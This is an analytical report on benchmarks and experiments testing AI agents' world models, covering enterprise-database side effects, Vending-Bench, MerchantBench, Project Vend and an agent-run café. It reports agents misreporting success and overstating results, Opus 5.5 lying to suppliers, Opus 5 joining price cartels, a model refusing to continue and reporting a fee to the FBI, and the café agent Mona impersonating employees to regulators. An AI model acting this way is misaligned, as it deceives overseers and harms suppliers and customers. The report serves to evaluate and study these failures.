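| Training method (Epoch AI) | Gain compared with a human method | After costly experiments | 15% and 2% of the gain |
| Unpublished questions (Kirgis and colleagues) | Original authors' judgement | After the work was finished | Both rejected |

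Missing feedback probably accounts for much of the difference in the table, but it doesn't fully explain Epoch AI's results, because those agents could run experiments and see what happened. The experiments were expensive, so it was important to predict which ones were worth running. Suppose each experiment costs $100, the budget is $3,000, and one in 500 plausible ideas works. An agent that picks at random has about a 6% chance of finding a good idea in 30 attempts. If better predictions narrow the choice to a group where one idea in 20 works, the chance rises to about 79%.

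That is the best argument for connecting these research failures with world models, but the studies don't prove the connection. An agent might predict experiments well and still test too narrow a range of ideas. It might also misread its results, and the overstated write-ups suggest that at least some agents did. An agent that wrongly thinks it has succeeded has no reason to keep looking. But the agents may also have known how weak their results were and overstated them anyway, since training can reward a convincing report.

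Unclear goals explain the agents' results on the unpublished questions better than their results on the training method, because Epoch AI's agents had a number to improve when they worked on the method. The agents given the unpublished questions, in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, had to decide what would count as a good answer, which normally takes years of experience in a field. Product work has the same problem, since a customer may recognise the right feature only after seeing several wrong ones.

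Limited memory seems less likely to be the main cause, although it can hurt an agent on a long project. No single copy of Claude needed to keep half a million lines in view during the Bun port, because the files, compiler and tests held the information the agents had to share. Research notes can preserve results in the same way, but the agent must still judge which ones matter, and a mistaken conclusion in the notes may mislead every later session.

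Researchers could test with fairly little effort whether agents fail because of poor prediction or poor judgement. They could give agents and experienced researchers the same list of proposed training experiments and ask both to forecast the outcomes. If the agents forecast as well as the researchers, poor prediction would be an unlikely cause of their failures. To test judgement, they could show the agents completed experiments, some of them flawed, and ask how much each one had established.

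## World of Workflows: predicting hidden side effects in a company's database

Researchers can easily check an agent's forecasts about a company database, because the database can log every change an action causes. In January 2026, the start-up Skyfall AI released a benchmark based on such logs, *World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026). In the benchmark, as with the partial refund, an action that looks harmless sets off automatic changes elsewhere in the system. It measures how well agents work in this system and how well they predict its behavior.

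### Assigning two laptops

The benchmark runs on a developer copy of ServiceNow, a platform that companies use to manage IT support, equipment and expenses. ServiceNow changes some of its data automatically through business rules and workflows. A business rule is a script that runs when somebody creates, edits or deletes a record, for example to fill in one field from another. A workflow is a longer process that can involve several steps and tables. The test system contains over 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows, and the agent can't see any of them. It acts on the system through 108 tools for creating, reading, updating and deleting records.

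In the paper's main example, users can only receive equipment that their clearance level permits. If an assignment leaves a user with more than three items, a hidden workflow lowers the user's clearance by one level. This triggers another workflow, which removes any item that now requires more clearance than the user has.

Suppose a user has clearance level 3 and already holds three items that require only level 1. An agent has to give this user two laptops, D and E, which both require level 3. (These figures are invented, but the workflows are the paper's.)

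| Agent's action | Response | What happens in the database |
|---|---|---|
| Assign D | Success | The user holds four items, so clearance drops to 2 and the system takes D away |
| Assign E | Success | The assignment breaks the clearance constraint, clearance drops to 1, and the system takes E away |

The agent sees two success messages and reports that the job is done, but the user has neither laptop and has lost two levels of clearance.

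The benchmark has 234 tasks of four kinds:

- 50 jobs for an agent to carry out, which take about 13 actions on average
- 50 recorded runs, in which a model has to identify the broken constraint and the action responsible
- 67 tasks of predicting which database changes a series of actions will cause
- 67 tasks of working out which actions caused a series of changes

Gupta and colleagues ran the jobs and the recorded runs under two conditions. With ordinary responses, the agent sees only what each tool returns. With full change logs, it also sees the table, field, old value and new value for each change, including changes made by hidden workflows. These logs can be long; one in the paper lists 88 changes in four tables.

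### Success with and without a broken constraint

For each job u, let G(u) be 1 if the final database meets the goal, or if the agent correctly reports that the job is impossible, and 0 otherwise. Let V(u) be 1 if the agent's run broke a constraint and 0 if it didn't. Over N jobs, the two success rates are

success = (1/N) Σ G(u)

constraint-respecting success = (1/N) Σ G(u) × (1 − V(u))

With ordinary responses, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached the goal in 16 of the 50 jobs but broke a constraint in 14 of those 16. Its success rate was therefore 32%, and its constraint-respecting success rate was 4%. These are the results for all four models:

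| Model | Success, ordinary responses | Without a violation | Success, full logs | Without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

The logs helped every model, more with avoiding violations than with reaching the goal. They also doubled Sonnet's cost per job, from $1.79 to $3.60. Even with the logs, Sonnet broke a constraint in 14 of the 29 jobs where it reached the goal.

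The 50 jobs are five variations on each of ten templates, so small differences between models mean little. Opus may have scored below Sonnet partly by chance. Both Claude models also sometimes returned output that the harness could not read, a problem unrelated to how well they understand a database.

### Scoring a forecast

To score a forecast, Gupta and colleagues compare the set of predicted changes P with the set of true changes T:

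overlap = |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|

The numerator counts the changes that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts those that appear in either. A predicted change counts only if the table, field, old value and new value are all correct.

When the agent assigns laptop D, the log records three changes: D's holder goes from nobody to the user, the user's clearance goes from 3 to 2, and D's holder goes back to nobody. Suppose a model predicts the first change and also that D's status will go from "in stock" to "in use". The prediction and the log contain four distinct changes between them and share one, so the overlap is 1/4, or 25%. A model that predicted only the new holder would score 1/3, or 33%, although it predicted neither workflow.

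GPT-5.1 averaged 18% on this measure, and Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 22%. (The prediction tasks did not include Opus.) Scores fell from 22–32% for a single action to 13–15% for five. As the laptop example shows, a model could reach such scores by predicting only the obvious changes.

When asked to infer an action from the database changes it caused, the three models chose the right tool 78% to 82% of the time, but got both the tool and all its parameters right only 18% to 28% of the time. They often gave a readable name where the answer key had an internal identifier, such as a username instead of the long code ServiceNow assigns to each user. The main text attributes 73.5% of errors to this confusion, but the appendix applies that figure only to mistakes in the user identifier field. In the field for an incident, which is a reported IT problem, the confusion caused 91.2%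 of mistakes.

Gupta and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign that the models treat a user as text rather than as an entity with properties and relationships. That may be too strong. The paper's own definition of the tool for updating an incident allows an "Incident ID or sys_id" in the field, so some of the answers marked wrong might have worked. An agent that gets an error message can also look up the right code. The mistake is more serious when the system accepts the wrong value without an error.

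### Missing information or poor modelling

No agent can predict the effect of a rule it has never seen and cannot infer. A new employee with the same instructions would also have assigned laptop D. The ordinary condition therefore partly tests the agent's access to information, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of 4% does not show that it is bad at modelling databases.

But the agents could see some of the changes, because some of their tools could read records. An agent that looked up the user after assigning D would probably have seen the lower clearance before it assigned E. The agents averaged 11 to 13 steps per job, no more than the work itself required, so they can't have made many such checks, and some of the failures happened because they didn't check.

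With full logs, the drop in clearance appears directly after the first assignment, so the agent doesn't have to look for it. Failures under this condition are therefore better evidence of problems with reasoning. Gupta and colleagues found that agents lost track of users and incidents as changes accumulated, and treated work as finished after a workflow had undone it. The agents rarely tried to reverse a violation. Some jobs were impossible to complete without breaking a constraint, and the prompt asked the models to report them, but no model recognised any.

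Even with full logs, the agents cannot see the rules. A log shows that the user's clearance fell but not why, and it arrives only after the action. If the first assignment causes a violation, even an agent that reads the logs perfectly can only repair the damage. The researchers also told the agents to follow the listed steps in order, which left less room to plan around a problem.

The recorded runs separate the two explanations better, because the model only has to explain what has already happened. Four models identified the broken constraint and the action responsible in 4% to 6% of runs with ordinary responses, and in 24% to 42% with full logs. On runs with a single violation, a slightly different group of models got 70% to 80% right with full logs, so models can often trace a side effect when they have the full logs. Runs with several interacting violations were much harder. They were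 also about twice as long, averaging 109,000 tokens against 53,000, so part of the difficulty may have been finding the relevant lines.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that companies need agents that learn a predictive model of hidden workflows. They work for Skyfall AI, which, according to the investment firm NextView, is building an "Enterprise World Model" to simulate the consequences of business decisions. This commercial interest is a reason to look for evidence from others, though the company has released the code for running the benchmark.

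The models are also about a year old. *WorkBench Revisited* (Styles and Miller, 2026) tested 24 models on simpler office tasks, such as sending emails and booking meetings, in a system without hidden workflows. GPT-5.1 completed 60% of the tasks and caused harmful side effects in 18%, while Claude Fable 5 completed 98% and caused harm in 1.9%. The tasks and answers have been public since 2024, so newer models may have seen them in training. Still, GPT-5.1's 2% on the ServiceNow jobs probably reflects some general weakness as well as the hidden rules.

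### Letting agents read the rules

In *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?*, Nair, Bechard and colleagues (2026) showed agents the rules and tested them on a benchmark called CascadeBench. Most of the team work for ServiceNow, which has a commercial interest here because its platform stores customers' rules in a form that software can read.

In CascadeBench, one action sets off a chain of three to seven business rules. The tables are synthetic, so models can't have memorised them. A model predicts the resulting changes but never carries out the action. Nair and colleagues compared three conditions: a model with no rules, an agent that could search the live system for the rules before answering, and a model that received all the relevant rules in its prompt. The overlap scores were:

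| Model | No rules | Agent looks up rules | Rules in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 10% | 32% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11% | 32% | 40% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 30% | 38% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10% | 31% | 41% |

Scores roughly tripled when the agents could look up the rules. A further analysis scored only whether a model named the right table and field. Without the rules, the models scored 56% to 58% on direct effects that follow from how the tables are set up. On changes that business rules made in other tables, three of the four scored zero and Opus scored 4%. Agents that could look up the rules scored 62% to 65% on those changes. Much of the apparent inability to predict side effects in a company's system is therefore a lack of information.

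Nair and colleagues also tried newer models on the prediction tasks from *World of Workflows*. Looking up the rules raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 32% to 44% for one action, and Claude Opus 4.6's from 40% to 45%. For five actions, Opus's score rose from 11% to 20%. These gains are smaller than those on CascadeBench, perhaps because the right rules are harder to find among thousands.

Even with all the relevant rules in the prompt, the models scored only about 40% on CascadeBench. The researchers examined two of these failures by hand. In one, marking an invoice as fully matched set off six rules and 44 changes. The model predicted 22 changes and got 15 right, so the predicted and actual changes overlapped on 15 of 51 distinct changes, or 29%. Across both cases, the model predicted 75% to 85% of the changes made by the first two rules but only 4% to 11% of those made by the late rules.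 It also left out most fields of newly created records. When a rule looped through many records, the model predicted a change to only one.

The prompt contained all the information needed, so this is a failure of modelling. But an agent with a copy of the system could run the rules instead of predicting their effects, which is how Nair and colleagues obtained the correct answers.

Training on past changes was a poor substitute for reading the current rules. After such training, and with the rules in its prompt, Google's Gemma-4-31B scored 92% on systems like those in its training data but 41% on CascadeBench. A copy without this training scored 38% on CascadeBench. Companies keep editing their rules, so a world model trained on last year's records may be wrong about this year's system. Reading the rules also has limits, because access controls may hide them from the agent, and some outcomes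 depend on the order in which the platform happens to run them.

### Agents that know the policies and have to act

CascadeBench tests only prediction. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to act, with the company's policies in their instructions. Its 1,150 tasks cover areas such as customer service, human resources and email, with 164 database tables in all. Scripts check the final database for the intended result, policy violations and unwanted side effects. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, completing 37.4% of the tasks.

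In one task, an agent had to attach a help article to a customer's case and email the customer. The policy required the label "suggested" for an article found by an automated search, but the agent labelled it "resolution". It also failed to find the customer's email address, which it could have reached by following links between three tables. Other agents guessed identifiers, declared jobs finished too early, or left out follow-up changes that a policy required. On tasks designed to be impossible, the best model refused without causing side effects only 54% of the time.

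Malay and colleagues also gave agents plans written by human experts. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score rose from 17% to 56% on customer service tasks, and from 18% to 33% on IT service tasks. When Claude wrote its own plan first, it scored only 27% on customer service tasks. The researchers conclude that planning is the main bottleneck. But an expert's plan also contains knowledge of which records depend on which, so the result is equally consistent with Claude having a poor model of the system.

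Newer models have done only slightly better. The testing company Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark. In July, its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5 passed 79% of the individual checks but completed only 51% of the tasks, because one failed check fails the whole task. In early December, its *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* still listed that score as the highest, although it also covers GPT-6.2 Astra at some effort settings.

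When much stronger models stop improving at about half marks, flaws in the benchmark may be part of the cause. Styles and Miller found mistakes in their own benchmark's questions and answer key, and correcting them raised GPT-4's score from 49% to 57%. Someone would need to check the remaining failures in EnterpriseOps-Gym by hand to see how many the agents caused.

### Rules that the agent has to find

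Real companies seldom put every relevant policy in an agent's instructions. Shepard and Salimans (2026) built AutomationBench for Zapier, a company that connects business software, to test whether agents can find the rules themselves. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task in which an agent must mark a sale as won and notify the right team. The agent has to find the email containing the policy for choosing the team. A spreadsheet lists two sizes for the customer's account, one of them out of date. An urgent support case, which requires a second notice, is filed under the customer's parent company.

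Scores on this benchmark have risen quickly. Artificial Analysis measures the share of objectives that a model completes without breaking a business rule. Its *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) reported a best score of 48.6% in July, for Claude Fable 5. By late November, its *AutomationBench-AA* listed Gemini 4 Neon at 79.3%. Zapier's own scoring is stricter and gives credit only for flawless tasks. By that standard, the top scores in each business area ranged from 43% of tasks in human resources to 68% in marketing and operations.

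So current models are much better than those of a few months ago at finding and following written rules. But Zapier's example task is easier than the laptop problem in one respect. The agent makes every important change itself, so it has to know the policy but doesn't have to foresee a chain of automatic reactions.

Some rules aren't written anywhere the agent can look. *AgenTest* (2026) searched for cases where customer service agents break business rules. Of the 89 bugs it found with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 45 involved a rule that appeared in neither the agent's instructions nor its tool descriptions, such as a ban on changing another customer's reservation. Only 17 came from misapplying a rule. An agent with good general knowledge of business might guess that it shouldn't change another customer's reservation, but a company can prevent the mistake more reliably by making the reservation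 tool reject the change.

Companies also can't rely on an agent to report its own failures. In one analysis of AutomationBench, Zapier found that models reported success on 72% to 91% of the tasks they failed, depending on the model. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) tested 19 models and found false claims in 290 of the runs that broke a rule. Most often, the agent claimed to have made a change that the system had refused. The paper recommends checking the system after an agent reports a change, which would also have revealed the two missing laptops.

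A company can add such checks because people wrote the rules its software follows. It has no such rules for how customers will react to a higher price, so an agent that sets prices has to learn from sales.

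## Vending-Bench: running a simulated business for a year

In February 2025, the company Andon Labs released *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine and has to learn from its sales what customers will buy. Backlund and Petersson made every step easy so that a failure would point to trouble keeping a business going rather than to one hard problem. The benchmark measures what they call "long-term coherence", which means pursuing a goal sensibly for a long time, as distinct from having a world model whose predictions agree with each other. It also tests whether an agent can acquire money, which both a useful business agent and a dangerous one would need to do.

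### How the simulation works

The agent starts with $500 and pays a daily fee of $2. It finds real wholesalers through web search and orders by email, and GPT-4o writes the wholesalers' replies. Goods reach the agent's storage a few days later. A second agent does what a person would do at the machine, filling its twelve slots, collecting cash and setting prices. A run lasts up to 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

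GPT-4o also sets three hidden numbers for each product: its base sales, a reference price p₀, and an elasticity e that determines how strongly sales respond to the price p. The simplest formula that fits the paper's description is

daily sales = base sales × [1 + e × (p − p₀)/p₀] × adjustments

The adjustments account for the day of the week, the month, the weather and the variety of products. The program then adds random noise and limits sales to the available stock.

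### One order of Red Bull

In its best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ordered 60 cans of Red Bull at $1.95 each, or $117 in total. It wrote in its email that it had 46 cans left, and that it sold 6 or 7 on an average day and 8 to 10 at weekends.

Suppose the agent sends this order on a Monday morning and the supplier promises delivery in four days. At 6.5 cans a day, the agent will sell 26 before Friday and have 20 left when the new cans arrive. It will then have 80 cans, which will last about 11 days, so it has to order again within a week. If the delivery comes a week late, the machine will run out on Sunday and miss about 30 sales. At a price of $3, that would cost $32 in profit, the equivalent of 16 days of fees.

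The agent also has to choose the price. Raising the price of Red Bull from the $3 reference price to $3.60 would increase its daily profit from $6.83 to $7.51 if the elasticity is −1.5, but reduce it to $5.36 if the elasticity is −2.5. The agent can find out which elasticity is closer to the true one only by changing the price and watching sales, which also vary with the weekday and the weather.

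Finally, it has to keep track of stock that is not in the machine. Even in its best run, Claude ordered new products when the machine ran low, although it already had some in storage.

### Runs that never recovered

Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task, but its worst run ended with $476. Every model had runs that failed, usually after the same mistake about a delivery.

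Suppliers emailed the agents an expected arrival date, and on the morning of that date the agents told their helpers to restock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helpers reported them missing. A person would have checked again later, but the agents tried to solve a problem that didn't exist.

In its shortest run, Claude also assumed that ten days without sales would end the simulation, so it declared the business closed. When the $2 fee continued, it reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime, and it refused every later reminder to continue. OpenAI's o3-mini made the same delivery mistake. Later, for about 1,300 messages, it wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the harness couldn't run. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, just before the goods arrived, and concluded that the supplier had cheated it. It then emailed the supplier every day, shortening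 the deadlines in its legal threats from 30 days to one second.

These agents drew far too strong a conclusion from one observation. If 5% of orders never arrive and half of the others arrive after the morning check, finding nothing in storage on the due date raises the probability that the order is lost from 5% to only about 10%. Waiting a day costs $2 and would usually show whether the order is lost.

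One agent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did correct itself after giving up on the business. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email, which had been in its inbox for most of that time, was dated after its attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

### Whether memory was the problem

The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history. Backlund and Petersson checked whether failures coincided with this window filling up. For each of nine models, they compared the average day on which sales stopped with the average day on which the window filled. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling on day 102, 51 days after its window filled. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped on day 25, 86 days before its window filled. The two dates were only weakly correlated (0.167).

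That is evidence against the idea that agents fail simply because their input keeps growing, but it is too weak to rule out memory as a cause. With nine data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Seven of the nine models also stopped selling after their context window had filled and they were losing their oldest messages, so forgetting could have contributed to those failures.

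In another experiment, GPT-4o mini ran the business with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. It did worse with the larger windows, and used its note-taking tools about as often in all three conditions. The experiment tested one fairly weak model with five runs per condition, so the result may not apply to other models. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet also made little use of stored information. It wrote a long summary of each day's business and never retrieved one, although writing the summaries may have helped it reason.

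### Dishonest suppliers and a full year

Andon Labs released a harder version, *Vending-Bench 2*, later in 2025. The agent again starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it now runs the business for a full simulated year. Its score is its bank balance at the end. Some suppliers quote unreasonable prices or deliver something other than what they offered, and even honest suppliers bargain. Deliveries can be late, trusted suppliers can go out of business, and customers can demand expensive refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A complete run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

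GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard on 23 September 2026 with an average of $15,515. The next day, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) added three models. By 15 November, Gemini 4 Carbon had taken the lead, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports. These are some of the results:

| Model | Average final balance | Reported |
|---|---|---|
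| Gemini 4 Carbon | $16,484 | 15 November |
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 23 September |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 24 September |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 23 September |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 24 September |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $9,628 | 15 November |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 | 23 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 24 September |

Astra's score on the leaderboard has a margin of error of $1,074 either way. That is more than the gap between Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, so more runs could easily change the order of the top two.

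The best agents now make a good profit in most of the simulation's conditions, but they may be earning far less than they could. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* reports an Andon Labs estimate that a strong human strategy could earn roughly $63,000 in the year. That is an average profit of about $171 a day, compared with $44 for Gemini 4 Carbon. Epoch AI concludes that top models reach only a small fraction of skilled human performance. That conclusion is slightly too strong, because the $63,000 is an estimate, not a score a person achieved. The one person who tried the first version of the benchmark earned less than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on average.

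### What a higher balance proves

Andon Labs finds that the best models tend to keep using their tools at a steady rate all year and to buy at good prices, either by negotiating persistently or by finding better suppliers. Neither habit requires a better forecast of what customers will buy, though better forecasts could also increase an agent's earnings.

Negotiation can save an agent a lot of money. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for each soda. It falsely told a new supplier that it was paying $1.00, a price its current supplier had refused, and the new supplier matched it. At 20 sodas a day, saving 35 cents on each adds up to about $2,500 a year, which is more than the gap between the results of Opus 5.5 and Opus 5. Bargaining requires some prediction of how a supplier will respond, but that is a different skill from predicting demand.

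Some of the profit came from dishonesty. Andon Labs found that all three models in its September test lied to suppliers. GPT-6 Sol also kept goods that nobody had charged it for, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A real company that did this could lose its suppliers or end up in court. An accurate model of a real market would include those risks, which these agents apparently didn't expect to face. Lying isn't necessary for a high score, however, since Andon Labs found no lies by GPT-6 Astra.

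Knowing the benchmark can also affect the result. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth even though it recalled from the original paper that each product has an elasticity, a reference price and base sales, and so knew which hidden numbers to estimate. 新智元 reports that it treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as a test question. It placed only small orders, which didn't qualify for wholesale prices, and paid 40% more than necessary. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Fable 5.2 had the best score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games when agents could keep only their own notes, so skill at working out the rules of a small new environment doesn't guarantee skill at running this business.

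A company would also subtract the cost of the agent. A simulated year costs $810 in fees with GPT-6 Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. Subtracting these fees reduces Astra's lead over Sol from $1,087 to $381.

Researchers could test how much forecasting matters by giving every agent the same fixed supplier prices and asking it each evening to predict the next day's sales and deliveries. They could then tell some copies the true price elasticities. If those copies earned much more, poor forecasts would have been limiting the others' earnings. Researchers could also change the sales formula to see whether an agent had learned from its own sales or was relying on what it remembered of the Vending-Bench paper.

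### Rivals at the same location

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at one location and can email each other. An agent's sales depend on its rivals' prices, so a demand estimate that was right last week can become wrong when a rival offers a discount. In four games between the models from the September test, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530, Opus 5.5 $8,094 and Grok 4.7 $7,930. All three had earned more alone, and GPT-6 Sol's average was 27% below its solo balance.

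Agents can avoid a price war by agreeing not to compete. In an earlier contest, GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a price cartel in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. An agent in a cartel can raise its balance without modeling its customers any better. Price fixing is also illegal in many countries.

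### The same problems in online retail

Vending-Bench's machine has twelve slots, and a formula designed by Andon Labs simulates its customers. *MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) instead bases an online shop on a year of real demand for 98,843 products from the Chinese wholesale site 1688. The agent chooses up to 50 products to list and can act twice a day for 365 days. The shop holds no stock. When a customer orders, the shop pays the supplier immediately but receives the customer's money only after delivery. Returns and bad reviews also come later and damage the shop's rating.

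The team ran each of eight models three times in each of two harnesses. ReAct is a minimal loop, while Hermes adds code execution, planning and memory. Three people with no e-commerce experience also ran the same shop, as did a simple rule-based program. The activity column below gives the share of decision periods in which the operator took any action during its least active 30 days.

| Operator | Final assets (thousand yuan) | Orders | Activity | Tool calls |
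|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 217.6 | 9,442 | 100% | 8,311 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, Hermes | 59.5 | 1,929 | 22% | 1,366 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Hermes | 52.9 | 3,251 | 66% | 4,831 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ReAct | 40.9 | 996 | 99% | 7,257 |
| Fixed rules | 24.5 | 1,605 | 100% | 3,236 |
| Qwen3.7-Max, ReAct | 20.7 | 925 | 11% | 815 |

The best agent reached 27.3% of the human average, and six of the sixteen combinations did worse than the fixed rules. The human average comes from just three people, and the study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 Carbon, which would probably do better. But the people were beginners, so special knowledge of online retail is unlikely to explain the gap.

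These results support only part of what Andon Labs found about steady tool use. Across the sixteen combinations, agents that used more tools tended to earn more. Many agents also did less as the year went on, as the early Vending-Bench agents had. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its shop could not recover and took no action in 355 of the remaining 523 decision periods. However, the program with fixed rules never stopped working, but it earned less than half as much as Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes, which was often idle. Qwen's average is uncertain because its three runs differed widely.

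People did better partly because they adapted to the seasons and to their growing budget. The products they listed were on average more popular than 56% of the catalogue in June, and more than 80% by December and January. As they earned more, they moved into more expensive goods, while several agents kept their prices roughly flat. Agents that adjusted their products to the time of year tended to finish with more money. These results are better evidence for the value of forecasting than a Vending-Bench balance is, although an agent can follow the seasons by reacting to daily market reports without predicting anything.

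Two similar benchmarks also show that an agent can be strong in one part of a business and weak in another. In *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol grew its starting money about 14-fold, the best result of 18 models, but came 16th at avoiding fraud. Two runs with GPT-5.5 went bankrupt on day 17, before any customer's payment had arrived. In *RetailBench* (2026), a simulated supermarket, even agents that survived to the end earned far less than the benchmark's reference strategy. They often gathered too little evidence before deciding and had no consistent plan.

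MerchantBench also recorded what some agents wrote in their memory, which shows how a false belief about a market can persist. Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. In the simulator, the expected hourly orders for a product are

λ = D × w × r × ℓ × (p/p₀)^(−ε)

D is the real demand for that product on that day, w the share that falls in that hour, r the effect of the shop's rating, and ℓ the effect of how long the product has been listed. The last factor in the formula depends on the product's price p, a reference price p₀ and its elasticity ε. The formula doesn't include the number of other products, so removing one doesn't send customers to the others. Claude still cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. It could have tested its belief at almost any time by putting ten products back and checking whether sales of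 the others fell.

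## Agents running real businesses

In 2025, Anthropic ran Project Vend, an experiment that put an agent in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office. It was a real version of the business that Vending-Bench simulates. The shop consisted of a small fridge, some baskets and an iPad for payment. Andon Labs supplied the equipment and the people who stocked the shelves. The customers were Anthropic employees who paid real money and enjoyed trying to trick the agent.

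### Project Vend

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic nicknamed it Claudius. It chose what to sell, set prices, ordered stock and answered customers on Slack. Its full history wouldn't fit in the model's context window, so it kept notes on its cash and plans.

The shop lost money in its first phase. Its value fell most steeply after a large order of metal cubes. An employee had asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, others made similar requests, and Claudius quoted prices without checking what the cubes would cost, so it sold them at a loss. Claudius could have avoided this loss without making a difficult prediction, by looking up the cost first.

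Claudius also passed up easy profits. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, it replied that it would keep the request in mind. It charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and kept doing so after a customer pointed this out. In both cases it had enough information to predict what customers would do. If it had a model of its customers, that model was not usable in the sense defined earlier, because it didn't improve these decisions.

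The discounts are harder to explain. Claudius offered 25% off to Anthropic employees, who made up about 99% of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed with the criticism and announced it would end the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. It may have forgotten its decision, since Anthropic says memory was a substantial problem in this phase. Or it may have remembered but given in because its training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests.

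Some of Claudius's beliefs were false from the start. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. On 31 March it described a conversation with Sarah from Andon Labs, a person who didn't exist, and the next morning it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic doesn't know what caused this episode.

### Checking before promising

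Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that in the second phase, weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic had moved to newer models, first Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then Sonnet 4.5. It had also given Claudius a customer database, a web browser, reminders, and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost.

One of the most effective changes was requiring Claudius to research the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. It then quoted higher prices and longer delivery times, but both were more realistic. A fixed check before payment had also helped agents in the WebShop experiment. Project Vend can't show how much the requirement helped by itself, because the models and tools also changed and the employees were getting tired of asking for discounts.

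Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, but this helped less. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Seymour approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic notes that both agents ran on the same model and shared many blind spots. Seymour also made simple mistakes. In one message it reported revenue of $2,649.20 towards a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was $12,350.80.

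Both agents remained gullible. One employee claimed that an entire part of the company had voted to name the chief executive "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After another suggestion, it announced that a staff member called Mihir had been elected the real chief executive. Anthropic also lent the system to *Wall Street Journal* reporters, who talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

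Gullibility is a failure to judge how much a statement proves. Customers who want a discount may claim to be entitled to one whether or not they are, so the claim is weak evidence, like the late deliveries that misled the early Vending-Bench agents. An agent that accepts the claim as true makes a large error in its belief about the state, and all its later predictions start from that error.

In another case, Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a fixed price for onions to be delivered months later, until an employee mentioned a 1958 US law that bans onion futures. They had wrongly predicted the consequences of the deal, although few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. Claudius made a less excusable mistake when it responded to a report of shoplifting by offering the employee who reported it a security job at well below California's minimum wage.

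### A café in Stockholm

In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm managed by Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini. Its instructions were to make a profit, be friendly, work out the details itself and ask for new tools if it needed them. *The barista is human*, an Associated Press report (Brooks, 2026), describes a capable start in which Mona arranged electricity and internet, got permits for food handling and outdoor seating, and opened accounts with wholesalers.

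Mona could also turn documents into plans. According to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026), it read the lease and listed tasks in order of priority, including the food registration, the landlord's approvals and a $13,000 deposit. Within days it had advertised for staff and was reviewing applications, and it later hired two baristas. But it impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators. Permits and contracts suit an agent because their requirements are written down, and an official or landlord can usually point out what is missing.

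Mona was bad at buying stock. It ordered 6,000 napkins, 3,000 rubber gloves and four first-aid kits for a tiny café. It placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, wasting $106 on delivery fees. It missed its main wholesaler's deadlines five times and had to place expensive emergency orders. One arrived at five in the morning, so a barista had to come in on his day off.

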